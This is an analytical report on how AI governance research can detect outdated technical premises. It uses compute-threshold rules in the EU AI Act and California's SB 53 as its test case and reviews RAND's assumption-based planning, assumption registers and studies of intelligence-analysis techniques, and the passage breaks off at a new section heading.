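# Methods for detecting outdated technical premises in AI governance research

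## Technical premises in AI governance research and how they go out of date

AI governance is the work of deciding which rules and institutions should apply to artificial intelligence and putting them into effect. Researchers in the field propose licensing schemes, reporting duties, export controls and treaties, and nearly all of these proposals depend on claims about the technology. For example, a rule that covers only models built with very large amounts of computing power makes sense only if building a dangerous model takes that much. This may be true when a researcher drafts the rule but false three years later, when a legislature is still working from the draft.

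A technical premise is a claim about how AI is built, or what it can do, that must be true for a governance proposal to work. Proposals also rest on value judgements about what deserves protection and how much risk is tolerable, and on political assumptions about what governments and companies will do. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains all three. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. This is a value judgement, which no discovery in machine learning could refute. Passing the law at state level partly assumed that the federal government would let it stand. That political assumption looks less safe now that the federal government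 has, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, actively opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models. The technical premise is in the law's definition of a "frontier model", which depends on how much computing power was used to train the model.

Technical premises are not always easy to separate from value judgments. To set a compute threshold, somebody must decide how capable a model has to be before it deserves scrutiny, then estimate how much computing power is needed for that capability. People who disagree about the threshold may disagree about either step, and evidence about training methods bears only on the estimate.

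### How a language model gets its capability

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them using data. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This gives it fluent language and a great deal of knowledge. Post-training is any training the developer does afterwards. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

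Reasoning training is a kind of post-training, largely by reinforcement learning, that teaches a model to work through problems step by step. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI development, gives the example of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 training steps. Those steps used about a fifth as much computing power as pre-training the base model.

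After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, and each run of the model is called inference. Inference also uses computing power, and developers can improve performance by using more of it, for example by letting the model reason at greater length before it answers. This is called inference scaling. It works especially well after reasoning training, because the model has learned to use the extra time. The training total does not include the computing power used for this improvement.

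That total, the training compute, is a count of arithmetic operations, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, so the chip's performance corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, about 5,300 such chips would need ten weeks to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times as many chips. Real training runs need more chips to finish in the same time, since no cluster works at its rated speed throughout.

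### Training compute as a proxy for capability

The laws of several jurisdictions rely on the premise that training compute is a good proxy for a model's capability, so this premise is a good test case for any method of detecting outdated ones. Heim and Koessler explain the reasoning behind it. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss (its prediction error). Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, because people can misuse a more capable model for more things and more people will come to rely on it. Each of these relationships is weaker than the one before, so Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

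Heim and Koessler still defend training compute thresholds on practical grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it afterwards, and because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies. Nobody can run capability tests on a model that does not exist yet, though such tests may be closer to what regulators care about. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. Pistillo and colleagues agree, and add that any such filter needs a mechanism for updating it.

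The United States was the first country to write the premise into a rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as Pistillo and colleagues record.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower and still applies. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A provider can contest the classification, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The amending regulation that entered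 into force on 27 July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The consolidated text of that date still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

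The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also set a lower threshold. They treat training compute of 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is general-purpose. The Commission acknowledges that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and that its approach may change. It also allows exceptions in both directions. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP falls outside the category if transcription is all it does well.

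California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, went back to the American figure. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms that it took effect in 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. More may follow. A panel convened by the governor recommended, among other things, that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026.

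### Three ways a premise fails

Suppose that a model's capability *K* is an increasing function of its training compute *C*, so that *K* = *f*(*C*). A regulator who wants to examine every model above capability *K*\* finds the compute *T* at which *f*(*T*) = *K*\* and writes *T* into the rule. The premise can fail in three ways, and each requires a different fix.

A compute threshold can go out of date because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train, so the same capability takes less compute each year. Carnegie Endowment (2025) raised this problem with SB 53 within weeks of its enactment. It noted that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and that efficiency gains could let developers train more capable and riskier models below it. If every developer's training becomes *a* times as efficient, the capability reached with compute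 *C* rises from *f*(*C*) to *f*(*aC*), and the regulator can restore the old coverage by lowering the threshold from *T* to *T*/*a*. After a tenfold gain, for example, the regulator would lower it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This works because models trained with more compute are still more capable, so their ranking hasn't changed.

A relation can weaken, so that compute stops tracking capability. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high, the second of which adds reasoning training and inference scaling. The score rises from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training compute was probably less than 10% of what GPT-4o's pre-training took. OpenAI has not published the figures, and Epoch AI is not certain that o1-high was built on GPT-4o. If the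 estimates are roughly right, two models with nearly the same training compute differ greatly in capability. In the notation above, capability has become *f*(*C*) + *e*, where *e* depends on how the developer spent the compute and varies widely between models. Lowering *T* catches more of the capable models but also more of the weak ones, and raising it misses more of both, so no value of *T* separates them properly.

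The thing governed can also change, when capability comes from outside the counted training run. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capability for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A rule that counts only the student's run would count only that 3%. Capability is now a function *g*(*C*, *D*), where *D* is everything the rule doesn't count, and *D* can grow while *C* stays fixed. A regulator could lower *T* until it caught every student, but it would then catch nearly every model and no longer work as a filter.

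Changing what regulators count can help. The European Commission includes the original model's compute when it decides whether a distilled version is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), so Epoch AI's complaint that current policies typically ignore the teacher model is too broad for the EU. The AI Act also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the Biden order did not. California's definition covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that a developer applies to an existing model, and it is hard to see how that wording would include a separate teacher model. But a larger total may be no better a proxy for capability, because, as Epoch AI notes, nobody understands well how the various uses of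 compute contribute to capability, separately or together. It would also miss sources of capability that use no training compute, such as giving a finished model a web browser and a coding environment, or inference scaling, on which the philosopher Toby Ord has based an argument about compute thresholds.

Epoch AI likewise argues that periodic updates to the threshold would be enough if algorithmic progress in pre-training were the only change, but that changes in the training process itself probably need more. The review clauses in the two surviving laws differ in how far they allow changes beyond a new number. Article 51(3) of the AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and names algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons, both of which are causes of drift. It also lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks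 and indicators, which leaves some room to address the other failures. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definition of a frontier model, so the department could in principle propose dropping compute. But it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this, and those criteria favour compute over most alternatives.

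Correcting even drift takes more than algebra, because people disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also list reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the models it covers pose little risk, or the burden on smaller developers as more of them exceed it. The EU now has this problem. In April, Bertuzzi (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one.

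### Keeping a dead premise and discarding a sound one

Somebody checking a premise can mistakenly keep one that is outdated or discard one that is still sound. These errors differ from the more familiar problem of a threshold that covers too many or too few models, which a badly chosen number can cause even when the premise behind it is sound.

If regulators kept the compute premise after it stopped being true, they would examine the wrong models and trust the selection because it rested on an official number. If they discarded the premise while it was still sound, they would lose a measure that they can apply before a model exists and that outsiders can verify. They would probably replace it with something slower and easier to dispute, and companies would have to adjust to a new rule for no good reason. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a related dilemma for AI policy in general,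 in which acting too early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting can leave society exposed to serious harm.

A checker could easily make either mistake with the compute premise. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended not counting post-training compute, partly because fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding a small robotics model. Their reading of the evidence was fair at the time, but the growth of reasoning training has since undermined it. Later authors tend to copy figures like these without the date.

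Researchers can just as easily discard the premise too soon, because it has a strong and a weak version. The o1 comparison is strong evidence against the strong version, that compute shows how capable a model is. It is much weaker evidence against the weak version, that the models most in need of examination will be among those with the most compute, which is all a filter requires. Epoch AI itself expects frontier capabilities to keep arising at the top of compute spending. Some apparent counterexamples do not test the premise. Carnegie Endowment points out that DeepSeek's models fell below California's threshold although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. That is a serious weakness, but it concerns the models' safeguards and is little evidence about whether compute tracks capability.

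A method for detecting outdated premises should therefore be judged both on how often it keeps outdated premises and on how often it rejects sound ones. An analyst could avoid the first error by rejecting a premise whenever a new training technique appears, or the second by never revisiting it, so avoiding only one of them is worth very little. How to balance the two errors depends on the rule. If a threshold only determines who files a report, keeping it a year too long may do little harm to the developers above it, but the same delay does much more harm if a dangerous model falls below the threshold and nobody is required to examine it.

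## Written lists of assumptions, with conditions for review

The easiest way to catch a failing premise is to write it down while people still believe it, along with what would show that it had failed. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a procedure for this around 1990 for the US Army. Parts of it have since reappeared in work on AI governance, but that work tends to omit the parts that matter most for spotting outdated premises, such as a time horizon and a warning sign that somebody has agreed to watch.

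### RAND's assumption-based planning

The Army was planning its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends. RAND's team thought trends were a poor guide to a very uncertain future, so they started from the Army's existing plan and looked for the assumptions it depended on. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the resulting method in five steps. The planner identifies a plan's important assumptions, works out which are vulnerable, chooses signposts that would show them failing, and then defines two kinds of precaution, shaping actions and hedging actions.

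They define an assumption as any claim about the future on which an organisation's plans or current operations rest. The claim need not be false or even doubtful to count, because people treat many uncertain claims as facts. Their example is the statement that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks, which sounds like a fact but depends on indirect measurement. Similarly, figures for the training compute of leading AI models are often outsiders' estimates, which are easy to repeat as if the developer had published them.

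The report *Assumption-Based Planning* calls an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly were the assumption false. The Army expected to fight alongside allied forces and had spent heavily on preparing for it, but this assumption fails the test because the Army's operations would have been the same if it had fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work passes, because the Army's concept of operations would fail without them. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title replaces "important" with "load-bearing", which is a better name because the test does not measure how much anybody cares about the subject.

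The same test can be applied to the technical premises of the EU's AI Act. The premise that training compute identifies the models that need examination is load-bearing, because if it is false, the presumption attached to 10²⁵ FLOP selects the wrong models and the Commission needs another way to choose them. The claim that language models learn by predicting the next token is not load-bearing, although it sounds more fundamental. If developers switched to a different training objective, the rule would still count the operations used in training.

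Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find and, according to Dewar and colleagues, probably the most rewarding. They recommend looking through a plan for statements of what the organisation will do, and asking what the world would have to be like for this to be the right choice. This works best with statements that rule something out. A decision to stress offensive operations is informative because an army could decide the opposite. A promise of excellent soldiers reveals little, since no army would set out to produce bad ones. For the Army's doctrine, the team read the planning documents, interviewed the people who wrote them and agreed with them on 23 assumptions, 15 of them explicit. Among the examples that Dewar and colleagues print, arguably only the implicit ones pass the test of importance, and a search of the documents for sentences beginning "we assume" would have missed them.

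Dewar later suggested that planners look for missing assumptions by showing their list to outsiders, with a note that it contains all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of. Somebody usually wants to add an obvious one that the planners missed. He also describes how stated assumptions become unstated again when a successful plan becomes standard procedure and people forget the reasons for it. This could easily happen to the assumptions behind a compute threshold that legislators copy from an earlier rule.

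The second step needs a time horizon, because every assumption fails eventually. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. This requirement gives some protection against discarding sound premises, since a critic has to name an event and argue that it could happen in time. The event only has to be plausible, and Dewar and colleagues warn against asking what will happen, because analysts then narrow the possibilities to their own best guess.

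To collect such events, the team asked 16 experts to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war, and having to guess the Army's role in the new world. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions, and their choices showed which changes they thought both possible and important. Fourteen experts completed all three rounds. The team then matched the questions with the Army's assumptions and selected four vulnerable assumptions for the next stage. The same exercise would suit a compute threshold, with a sleep of perhaps three years, and somebody would probably ask whether developers still use most of their computing power for training. Dewar and colleagues admit that they have no systematic procedure for the matching, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. They want people who know the organisation for the first step and think outsiders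 may do better at the second.

A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. It should be unambiguous and hard to fake, and making it unambiguous is usually harder. One of the Army's assumptions was that the United States would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability. If the United Nations stepped into one conflict instead, that was weak evidence against the assumption, and even stepping into three out of four would not have settled the question. Planners have to judge how many such cases would count, and how to weigh the cases that point the other way. The Army's planners found signposts for weapons technology easier, because a public demonstration normally comes some years before an army can use the weapon. AI gives less warning of this kind, since a company can use a new training method without demonstrating it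 to anyone. Planners should also decide who will watch each signpost, who will often be someone outside their own organisation.

Shaping actions are meant to influence whether an assumption fails, and hedging actions are meant to prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, having an unreliable car repaired before a dinner is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. Dewar and colleagues also describe how the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell planned a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment made sense only if gas stayed expensive, which depended partly on an informal agreement that Europe would buy no more than 35% of its gas and oil from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners worked through a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up and Europe dropped the limit. They listed the politicians and economists who might lead such a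 change, including Mikhail Gorbachev, and watched for their rise. Shell also made an extra effort to cut the platform's cost, which would pay off whether or not the scenario came true.

For a compute threshold, a regulator could take a shaping action by counting more of the compute behind a model, such as the teacher model's compute in distillation, so that the total tracks capability more closely. It could hedge by preparing capability tests to use if the total stops being informative. Whether it has to prepare them now depends on how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there will be, and how long the precaution takes to work. If a regulator needs a year to agree on tests and expects six months' warning, it has to start before the signpost appears.

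There is little evidence that these methods work. Dewar and colleagues say that no short-term test can prove a planning method, and that even following one plan for years would not help without a rival plan to compare it with, so they ask instead whether planners find the method useful. Dewar reports that all four of the main US armed services have used it, as have a water district and a Fortune 100 company. In late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. This surprised the head of planning, and the market turned before the company had fully considered the alternative. In 1987, the team flagged the assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the Army changed its doctrine in response. That assumption has since become more secure. Dewar counts the second case as a success, but a sceptic could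 call it a false alarm, and we can't tell which is right without a count of how many flagged assumptions failed. Controlled trials are needed to test whether such checks improve judgement.

### Finding the assumptions in AI governance proposals

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, did something close to RAND's first step for AI. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and they examined five American proposals:

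- OpenAI's 2023 statement of its approach to frontier risk
- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a framework by three civil society groups
- a paper by 24 scholars on regulating frontier AI
- California's SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53 that the governor vetoed in 2024
- a framework by four US senators for reducing extreme risks

For each proposal, they asked four questions (why govern, what to govern, who governs and how) and derived assumptions by checking whether the answers were consistent. SB 1047, for example, required developers to hire third-party auditors, so comparing "who" with "how" yields the assumption that such auditors exist and can do the work. Comparing the goals with the tools yields another kind of assumption, such as that watermarking AI output reduces harm. This method is more systematic than RAND's advice to read closely and interview the authors, and another team could repeat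 it. But it finds only the assumptions a proposal needs to be coherent, so it can miss that a coherent proposal relies on a two-year-old picture of AI training.

The assumptions that the proposals share are mostly about people and institutions. Four of the five proposals assume that government has the talent and capacity for technical work such as setting standards. Four assume a working audit sector, and four assume that developers can turn high-level guidance into practice. All five need risk-management standards, disclosures by companies and some way for developers, users and government to share information. Techniques such as preventing the theft of models, watermarking, tracing harms to their source and monitoring the use of computing power each appear in only two or three proposals.

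Some of these assumptions were already doubtful when CSET published. Narayanan and colleagues cite research that found that auditors lacked independence and audit standards were poorly defined, and they note that nobody has standardised incident reporting. They advise investing in whatever several proposals need, for instance by funding channels for sharing information. In RAND's terms this is a shaping action, and it is sensible because it is useful under more than one policy.

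The study's list also includes the compute premise, worded as the use of compute thresholds as a proxy for performance and risk. Both government proposals, SB 1047 and the senators' framework, rely on it. But the study records only that a proposal makes an assumption, not how well the evidence supports it or what would show that it had failed. The study also mentions that people often present compute limits as fairly easy for governments to adjust as demand changes. The EU's experience so far does not support this.

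A blank cell in CSET's tables means that a proposal does not address an assumption, not that it rejects it. A count such as "four of five" is therefore the number of proposals that mention or need an assumption, and the fifth may well agree with it. Narayanan and colleagues say that their five cases do not represent the sectors they come from. They sort assumptions into those about facts, capacity, mechanisms and values, and note that these depend on each other, but leave the analysis of those dependencies to others.

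The more serious gap for detecting outdated premises is that the study leaves out timing. Narayanan and colleagues dropped the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely discussed the order of their measures. As a result, they say, it is unclear whether the proposals' authors thought an assumption was already true or expected it to become true. The tables also don't distinguish a premise that was true in 2023 and has since failed from one that was never true. Narayanan and colleagues also suggest that assumptions may last longer than the details of the proposals built on them. This is plausible for the assumption that auditors are needed, but the opposite has happened with compute. The EU's figure of 10²⁵ is still in place, although reasoning training has weakened the premise behind it.

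### Recording evidence, confidence and expiry

Two proposals from 2026 would add what the CSET tables lack. Neither has had a trial in AI governance research.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts about quantitative models of AI risk, such as estimates of the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. These models contain many parameters, such as how often attackers try, how skilled they must be and how much an AI system helps them, and each parameter rests on an assumption. Checking such a model against outcomes is nearly impossible because the catastrophes it describes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues propose the easier task of recording the assumption behind every parameter, the evidence for it and the modellers' confidence in it. When news arrives, the model's maintainers can then see which parameters it affects.

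Working at the level of parameters also lets a modeller apply RAND's test of importance by calculation. The modeller varies a parameter and sees how much the result changes, rather than judging whether the plan would change if an assumption were false. Jackson and colleagues note that an error in a parameter may matter less if the final estimate hardly changes. A legal threshold has no such model behind it, so applying the test to the compute premise still requires judgement.

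Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update, but they generally thought that changes in the evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed calendar alone was not enough. A calendar is too slow when the field moves quickly and wastes effort when nothing has changed. Jackson and colleagues suggest several triggers, including the release of a significantly more capable model, a new type of attack and the results of a new capability evaluation. They also list the invalidation of a core assumption, but that trigger is circular, because the difficulty is noticing the invalidation. The other triggers are useful only if somebody has access to the information and a mandate to act on it. Participants worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation were already short of resources.

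In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) proposes that every governance document declare which events end its validity, how long it can go without a review even if none of them occurs, and who is responsible for starting a review. The idea comes from aviation, where the standard DO-330 covers software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft. If an approved tool changes, the applicant must have it approved again to the extent that the change affects it. If only the tool's operating environment changes, the approval carries over once the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent.

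Zietsman adds a third kind of limit, for documents whose assumptions fail without any particular event or date. His example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Engineers can verify that its neural network reproduces a reference table exactly, but the table assumes perfect sensors and cooperative pilots in the other aircraft. If the sensors are poor, matching the table doesn't guarantee safety. Compute thresholds can fail in the same way, because a regulator could measure every model's training compute correctly and still examine the wrong models. Zietsman calls this kind of limit a direction for research. It still lacks most of what a checker would want: a classification of assumptions, ways to monitor them and a rule for deciding when one has failed.

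Zietsman scored 34 governance documents and reports that none contained an expiry condition. Most were instruction files that tell AI systems how to behave, so the result is weak evidence about policy research. He also designed the scoring scheme himself, a circularity he acknowledges, but this matters less than the choice of documents because an expiry condition is easy to recognise.

Aviation's default, under which approval lapses unless somebody renews it, also suits a software tool better than a law. If the 10²⁵ threshold lapsed whenever the Commission missed a review, the EU would lose it through neglect, even if its premise were still sound. It would be safer to keep the threshold and developers' duties in force after the review date, but bar anyone from citing the premise as supported until somebody had checked it again.

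### Review duties in law

Legislators have dealt with the problem by assigning someone to review the definitions. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to keep the compute threshold up to date but sets no deadline. Article 97 gives the Commission the power to amend the threshold for five years from 1 August 2024 and requires a report at least nine months before that period ends, so by about the start of November 2028. But the report is about the delegation of power, which renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, so the Commission could satisfy Article 97 without addressing whether 10²⁵ is still the right number.

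The Commission can correct the threshold's mistakes by designating individual models, on its own initiative or, according to the text on the AI Act Service Desk, after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel. Repeated alerts about models below the 10²⁵ threshold would also be good evidence against the premise, though Article 51 does not require the Commission to treat them that way.

Unlike Article 51(3), California's SB 53 sets a date for review, and the first yearly review is due in less than three months. But the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further. As Narayanan and colleagues describe it, a state agency would have issued regulations from 2027 that updated the definition in line with scientific developments and international standards. The senators' framework asked only for a body that would study new challenges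 and report to Congress.

None of these provisions specifies how much has to change before the definition is revised. Similarly, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) found that four prominent frameworks, including the AI Act and the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, all had some mechanism for adapting, but none specified what type of information should trigger it. For example, the paper says it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before it added or removed an entry on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems.

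They do not think this is necessarily a defect. Rules that try to cover every contingency work poorly for a technology that develops unpredictably, and an open-ended standard lets regulators respond to things nobody foresaw. They also argue that when risks spread quickly, waiting for complete information can be far worse than acting early, and a clause that required a particular kind of proof would encourage waiting.

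This is a good argument against a clause that changes the threshold automatically when some measurement crosses a line, but a much weaker one against a clause that then only requires the regulator to review the threshold and publish its decision. The regulator could still leave the threshold unchanged, or act earlier for other reasons. Without such a requirement, outsiders cannot tell whether a regulator that does nothing has reviewed the threshold. When Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, the Commission might have examined the premise and found it sound, or might not have examined it at all. SB 53's annual deadline at least makes it obvious when a review has been missed. But it has the weakness that the risk-modelling workshop saw in calendar-based reviews, since a new training method that appears in February may not be considered until the following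 January.

### A register entry for the compute premise

An assumption register combines these pieces. The example entry below covers the EU's threshold. No organisation has adopted the entry, and its confidence figure, signpost and dates are invented.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | With few exceptions, the general-purpose models that most need examination in the EU are trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. |
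| What depends on it | The presumption in Article 51(2) of the AI Act, and through it the duties to evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. If the statement is false, the Commission needs another way to choose models. |
| Evidence for | Scaling laws connect training compute with lower prediction error. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep arising at the top of compute spending. |
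| Evidence against | OpenAI's o1-high far outscored GPT-4o, probably for less than 10% more training compute. Distilled models can keep most of a teacher's capability for little compute of their own. Inference scaling adds capability that the total leaves out. |
| Confidence | 75% that the statement will still be true on the review date. |
| Signpost | Two or more models rank in the top ten on an agreed set of capability tests, although independent estimates put their training compute clearly below 10²⁵ FLOP. |
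| Owner | A named researcher at the organisation that maintains the register. A separate measurement group watches the signpost. |
| Review date | 1 April 2027, or within 30 days of the signpost if that comes first. After a missed review, the entry reads "unsupported". |
| Fallback | Designate models below the threshold individually, on the basis of capability tests. Agree on the tests now. |

The statement is the weak version of the compute premise. An entry for the strong version, that compute shows how capable a model is, would already be marked "failed". A careless reader might take that as a reason to abolish the threshold.

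The threshold is useful only if few dangerous models fall below it and few harmless ones fall above it, and the entry also covers only the first of these assumptions. The second needs its own entry, with a signpost such as the share of models above 10²⁵ in which examiners find nothing of concern. Separate entries would help with the dispute over whether to raise or lower the threshold. Finding many dangerous models below it is a reason to lower it or add another test, while finding many harmless ones above it is a reason to raise it. If both assumptions fail, changing the threshold alone won't fix both problems.

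The signpost requires two models because one could be the result of a bad estimate, as with the single UN intervention in RAND's example. This delays the warning. The signpost also requires estimates that are clearly below the line, since developers often do not publish their training compute and one that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to understate it. The quality of these estimates depends on the available measurements. The owner and the measurement group are separate because an owner who has built a proposal on a premise will be reluctant to report its failure. The risk-modelling workshop wanted different organisations to support and audit a model for much the same reason.

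Such an entry might have caught an older claim. In 2024, Heim and Koessler left post-training out of their recommended compute count. Suppose they had recorded the claim that post-training uses little compute, with a signpost at 15% of pre-training compute, just above the highest figure they accepted. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, at about 20%, would have exceeded it. The 15% figure follows from their own evidence, so they could have set it without foreseeing reasoning training, although the right signpost is easier to choose in hindsight.

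None of the works discussed here names a governance organisation that publishes a register of this kind. This is only weak evidence that nobody publishes one, because none of the works was designed to find one. The CSET tables come closest, but they are a single snapshot without confidence levels, signposts, owners or review dates. An organisation might also keep a register privately, since a list of a proposal's weakest premises would help the proposal's opponents. Dewar and colleagues recommend going over even the assumptions that an organisation would rather not mention, in private if necessary.

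## Trials of structured assumption checks

An assumption register takes time to write and more time to maintain, so it matters whether making assumptions explicit improves judgement. There seems to be no trial of this in AI governance. The best evidence is indirect and comes from intelligence analysis and psychology. Intelligence analysts mostly judge what foreign governments are doing or will do, and volunteers in psychology experiments judge emergency plans or their own chances in a sports prediction game. Neither task is much like checking whether a claim about AI training is still true, but both require people to notice that something they take for granted is wrong.

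### The key assumptions check

American intelligence agencies took a strong interest in assumptions after they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (Treverton and Gabbard, 2008) recounts that an official commission found analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions" about Saddam Hussein's intentions. The agencies now promote structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to expose an analyst's reasoning and counteract bias. In one of the most common, the key assumptions check, analysts write down the assumptions that guide how they read the evidence and then question each one.

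Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), describe a CIA paper that used the check to challenge a widely shared judgement. The CIA's analysts identified four assumptions behind the judgement. For each, they weighed the evidence for and against, noted what they did not know, and worked out what would follow if the assumption were wrong. They also looked for signs that it had become outdated. An appendix gave their confidence in each assumption, any dissenting views, and how much the conclusion depended on it. These records cover most of the fields in an assumption register, but not a review date or the person responsible for the next check.

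### RAND's review of intelligence products

That paper was one of 63 intelligence products that Artner and colleagues reviewed in a pilot study for RAND. They read 29 CIA assessments posted during two weeks of July 2014, 14 National Intelligence Council products posted that month, and 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013. Only 18 visibly used a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. These were six of the CIA assessments, four of the Council's products and eight of the 2013 papers.

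Those 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgements better. The few that used an assumptions check did this most clearly. The papers outside the 18 tended to predict a single outcome, usually that current trends would continue, and many of the CIA papers among them did not state their assumptions.

In RAND's summary of the study, Artner and colleagues report that even in papers that used the techniques, key assumptions and the logic behind particular techniques were sometimes unclear. Most of the 2013 scenario papers did not explain how the scenarios were developed, and some papers described warning signs too generally to be measured easily. Many National Intelligence Council papers opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternatives in case one was wrong. A governance paper could easily do the same by listing "compute tracks capability"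 on its first page and never mentioning it again.

The pilot is weak evidence that the techniques work. Artner and colleagues rated the papers by their own judgement and did not check whether any conclusions proved accurate. Better analysts may also be more likely to choose the techniques. A paper that presents three scenarios will almost by definition cover more outcomes than a paper with one forecast.

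### Who uses the techniques, and which have support

Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, combined a survey of 80 analysts at one American intelligence agency with a systematic review of research. One in three analysts reported never using the techniques, although a 2004 law requires them. Analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had more training in them or valued them more, while time pressure made no significant difference. The result for time pressure is surprising, because almost everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow. If the survey is right, an organisation that wants its researchers to keep a register should probably train them, not just give them extra time. But the survey covered only one agency and shows only a correlation.

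For the systematic review, Coulthart evaluated 12 core techniques using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming, and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the group's view. The key assumptions check is not among them. This may be because few people have tested it rather than because it fails, but either way advocates of registers cannot cite the review as support.

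The review also found that face-to-face collaboration reduced creativity and that conflict tended to improve the quality of analysis. Team members could therefore each list a proposal's premises on their own before they meet, and then argue about the combined list. However, Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which a devil's advocate did not necessarily get people to re-examine their assumptions and sometimes left them more confident in the view they already preferred.

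### Experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses

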